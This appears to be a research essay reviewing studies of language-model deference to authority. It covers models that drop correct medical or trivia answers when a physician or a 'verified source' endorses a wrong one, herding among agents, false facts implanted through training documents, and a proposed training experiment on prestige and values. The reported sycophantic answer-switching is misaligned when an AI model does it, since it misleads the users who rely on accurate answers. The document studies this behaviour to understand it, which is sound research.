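The model did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer than when the student endorsed a wrong one. Two Gemma models showed the same pattern. A novice's endorsement may have made the models less likely to choose the endorsed answer.

Comparisons with the unendorsed questions are less reliable. Mammen and colleagues didn't let the models write anything before answering. They read each answer from the probabilities a model gave to the answer letters, and several models did little better than guessing. The results for the four reasoning models also don't show how they would answer if they could reason first. Qwen-2.5-14B was 18 percentage points more accurate on these questions when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer than with no endorsement, so the added line must have had some effect besides lending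 support to an answer. Comparing ranks avoids this problem because every rank came with the same line. Qwen was 24 points less accurate when a physician endorsed the wrong answer than when a first-year student did.

### Inside three small models

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) used the same four medical ranks to study what happens inside a network when it defers. All four people endorsed the same wrong answer. On questions the models had previously answered correctly, a physician's endorsement left accuracy at 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. Lower ranks had less effect. In Gemma, the chief resident changed 291 answers, the third-year student 117 and the first-year student 68. The researchers report about 60% accuracy without an endorsement, but it should be 100% on questions chosen this way, so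 the size of the fall is uncertain.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at any one of them. When the physician endorsed the wrong answer, that answer overtook the right one at layer 17 of 32 in Llama, 28 of 42 in Gemma and 29 of 36 in Qwen. Llama's layer is only about halfway through the stack, though Joswin and colleagues describe all three as late.

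They also trained small classifiers, on questions without a hint, to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity. On questions where the physician changed Gemma's answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the physician's opinion erased the correct answer from the network. However, the classifiers may have learned to read whichever letter the model was about to choose, which would change when its answer did. In one of their examples, Gemma still had the medical knowledge: it wrote the same correct account of a diabetic patient's condition with and without the physician's opinion, but with the opinion it chose an option that contradicted the account. In another, Qwen changed the medical facts to fit the physician's opinion, treating a caramel-like smell as a sign of the wrong disease.

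The researchers next tried to reproduce deference without an endorsement. They recorded how the physician's opinion changed the models' activity on each question, then added that change when the models answered the same question without the opinion. This reproduced between 63% and 82% of the switches to the wrong answer. Adding the average change across all questions had almost no effect, so they infer that the models have no general signal for "trust this more". But the endorsements favored different letters, so averaging may have removed the information about which one to choose. Mammen and colleagues found a more general signal. They took the average difference in activity between answers written in an expert's style and answers written in a novice's, with no titles attached. Subtracting this difference made models less likely to follow a physician's wrong endorsement.

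### A note from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested five open and three commercial models on trivia questions, which the models answered in their own words. They added a note before some questions beginning "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, the note changed between 45% (GPT-5.4) and 88% (Grok-4.20) of the answers that had been correct without it. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, changed only 0.6%, though the scoring program could read only about 77% of its answers.

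Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time when the note said one source suggested that answer "might be" right, and 67% of the time when the note said the source was verified.

Kumar and Chopra also tested the same wrong answers with an endorsement from the user, who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure". Compared with no endorsement, GPT-OSS's rate of wrong answers rose by 79 percentage points after the source's note, but by only 21 points after the user's claim. For Grok, the increases were 80 points and 1 point. The two effects were closer in size in Qwen3.5 and the OLMo models. Who was speaking can't explain all of these differences, because the source's "verified" is stronger than the user's "pretty sure" and the two claims appeared in different places.

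To test whether the two kinds of deference are separate inside a model, the researchers identified the pattern of activity that each kind of endorsement added. They then removed one pattern at a time and measured how often the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer.

| Model | Pattern removed | Change in following the source | Change in following the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
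| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 points | +8.4 points |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 points | −16.1 points |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 points | −37.2 points |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 points | −33.8 points |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the internal pattern for either "source" or "user" mainly reduced deference to that kind of speaker. The two kinds of deference were less clearly separated in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user pattern did. A stricter test kept the claim's wording the same and changed only the named speaker. In all three models, shifting the internal activity from "source" towards "user" then closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two.

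Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a closer connection between deference to users and deference to trustworthy sources in newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted an answer 78% of the time when a user suggested it and 98% of the time when a trustworthy source did. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus resisted bad advice partly by ignoring advice in general. Instructions not to defer to users also made models less responsive to sources.

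The two sets of results are compatible. Kumar and Chopra's source and user patterns were nearly identical (a similarity of 0.90 or more, where 1 is a perfect match). They suggest that most of the pattern reflects the fact that somebody endorsed an answer, while a small remainder depends on who endorsed it. A model could therefore be generally inclined to accept endorsements and still treat sources and users differently.

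Flattery seems to explain little of this deference. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answers or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases.

### When deference is sensible

A model that gives up a correct answer for a wrong one may still have had good reason to switch. Suppose it gives its own answer a 60% chance of being right and divides the rest equally among three others. A physician who is right 90% of the time then endorses one of those three. If mistaken endorsers are equally likely to pick any wrong answer, the physician's choice has about an 81% chance of being right, and the model should switch. If the endorsement comes instead from a first-year student who is right 40% of the time, the model should keep its own answer, which has about a 53% chance of being right, compared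 with 24% for the student's choice.

Sensible inference would therefore also make models defer more to higher-ranked sources. Shapira and colleagues found a similar increase in deference when they stated how often a source had been right before, which is information about success rather than prestige. As with people, the test of a prestige bias is whether models still give weight to rank after being told it is uninformative.

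In a test described in *Prestige over merit* (2025), a language model rated identical manuscripts higher when they appeared to come from prestigious universities. The paper treats this as bias because the text was the same. But a reviewer might reasonably take a university's reputation as evidence about the parts of a manuscript that are hard to check.

### Titles, labels and followers

The two medical studies test a first-order cue, the endorser's title. Neither study showed the models anyone consulting, watching or copying the physician. Kumar and Chopra's "verified" label isn't clearly a cue of either kind. It suggests that somebody has checked the source, but it doesn't identify the source or indicate whether anyone respects it.

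Human tests of prestige bias mostly used second-order cues, such as how long other players had looked at an arrowhead or how often others had copied someone. Participants usually chose among several people and knew little about the task. The models in the three studies saw only one endorser, and some of the results measure how often they abandoned answers they already had right. The studies are therefore good tests of whether authority can override knowledge, but they don't closely reproduce the situation of a novice deciding whom to learn from.

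Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put models in a position closer to the novice's. They gave 13 open models conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations, so the models could rely only on the sources. All 13 tended to side with the newspaper that had more readers or the social media account that had more followers, which are second-order cues. Academic titles had only a weak effect, perhaps because a title is little help in judging where an invented company has its headquarters, whereas a physician's title is relevant to medical questions.

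Repetition outweighed these preferences. The models usually favoured a government source over a social media user, but all of them switched when the user's information appeared twice. When two users supported the same information but it appeared only once, the models mostly still favoured the government source. They apparently responded to repeated text rather than the number of supporters, unlike the children who copied three people over one person acting three times.

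Citations are another second-order cue. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models responded fairly consistently to a journal's H5-index, a measure of how often its recent papers are cited, but less consistently to follower counts. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour sources with fewer followers, but in practice it could give more weight to sources with more.

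Language models can also be swayed by what is popular, regardless of who chose it. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had AI agents choose songs by title, read the lyrics and decide whether to recommend them. Some agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. Across 13 models, seeing these counts moved recommendations away from independent choices about nine times as far as similar counts had moved people's choices in an earlier experiment. The comparison is rough because the people had listened to real songs. The effect is closer to conformity than to prestige bias, since the counts showed the popularity of the songs, not of the agents recommending them.

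Outside the laboratory, some AI agents have copied what was most visible to them. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied agents that used a public wiki to help one another with a timed test. Agents were much more likely to write on a page that appeared often in the list of recent edits. Once a page had a few authors, having more did not affect how likely agents were to write on it. The agents had little chance to learn who was respected, since each ran for only about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards.

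### Why a changed answer is not a new value

A language model that accepts a physician's answer has changed what it reports about a medical fact, but its priorities may be exactly the same as before. The conversation also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it will give its original answer in a new conversation without the physician. In Henrich and colleagues' model of leadership, the language model would be a follower who copies the leader but retains nothing afterwards.

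Even factual beliefs are less stable when a model gets them from its prompt than when it learns them in training. In *Believe It or Not*, researchers gave a language model false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents. Both methods affected how the model did related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But the model often abandoned the facts in its instructions when the researchers told it to reason from first principles, or when another model argued against those facts. It mostly kept the facts it had learned in training, except the most implausible ones.

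Researchers would have to vary a source's standing during training, and keep everything else the same, to show that a model had acquired a value because of the source's prestige. They could then test the model like the carpenter's apprentice, in new situations where the source is absent and acting on the value means giving something up.

### An experiment on prestige and values

Researchers could train a language model on stories about two equally skilled boatbuilders, Mara and Ines. In the first set of stories, apprentices seek out one of them, watch her work and copy how she ties her apron, but pay little attention to the other. Mara is the admired one in half the training runs and Ines in the other half. The apprentices copy only something trivial, because if they copied the admired builder's honesty, the stories would contain more examples of honesty as well as more admiration.

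The second set of stories would be the same in every run and include no apprentices. Mara tells buyers about hidden faults even when it loses her a sale. Ines keeps quiet to protect her workmates' wages. The two women appear equally often, sound equally helpful, and benefit equally from their choices. They must also be right about boats equally often, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that language models can learn more from sources that have been reliable.

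The test would mention neither woman and have nothing to do with boats. For example, the model might be working towards a target in a spreadsheet and find that it has made an error. Nobody else would notice the error, and reporting it would mean missing the target. Suppose the models report such errors 60% of the time if the apprentices admired Mara and 50% if they admired Ines. The second set of stories was the same for all the models, so the ten-point difference would have to come from the women's standing or from chance. To rule out chance, the researchers would need many separate training runs, because a thousand answers from one trained model show only how that run turned out.

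Further versions could test which kinds of standing affect the model's answers. People could stare at Mara because of a scandal in one version, and obey her out of fear in another. If either influenced the model as much as admiration did, the model would be responding to attention or power in general. A version in which Mara holds a grand title but nobody seeks her out would separate the effect of first-order cues from that of second-order ones.

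If standing made no difference, the researchers would have to check that the original models had learned anything from the stories. They could ask those models which woman the apprentices respected, and train a new model on Mara's stories alone to see whether it became more honest. If the original models answered correctly and the new model became more honest, the lack of an effect would be evidence against prestige bias.

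If standing did make a difference, the researchers should repeat the test after the ordinary training that turns a language model into an assistant, to see whether the difference lasts. They should also leave out the test situations that most resemble the stories. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a check of this kind on beliefs, in which removing the most similar situations hardly changed the effect of training.
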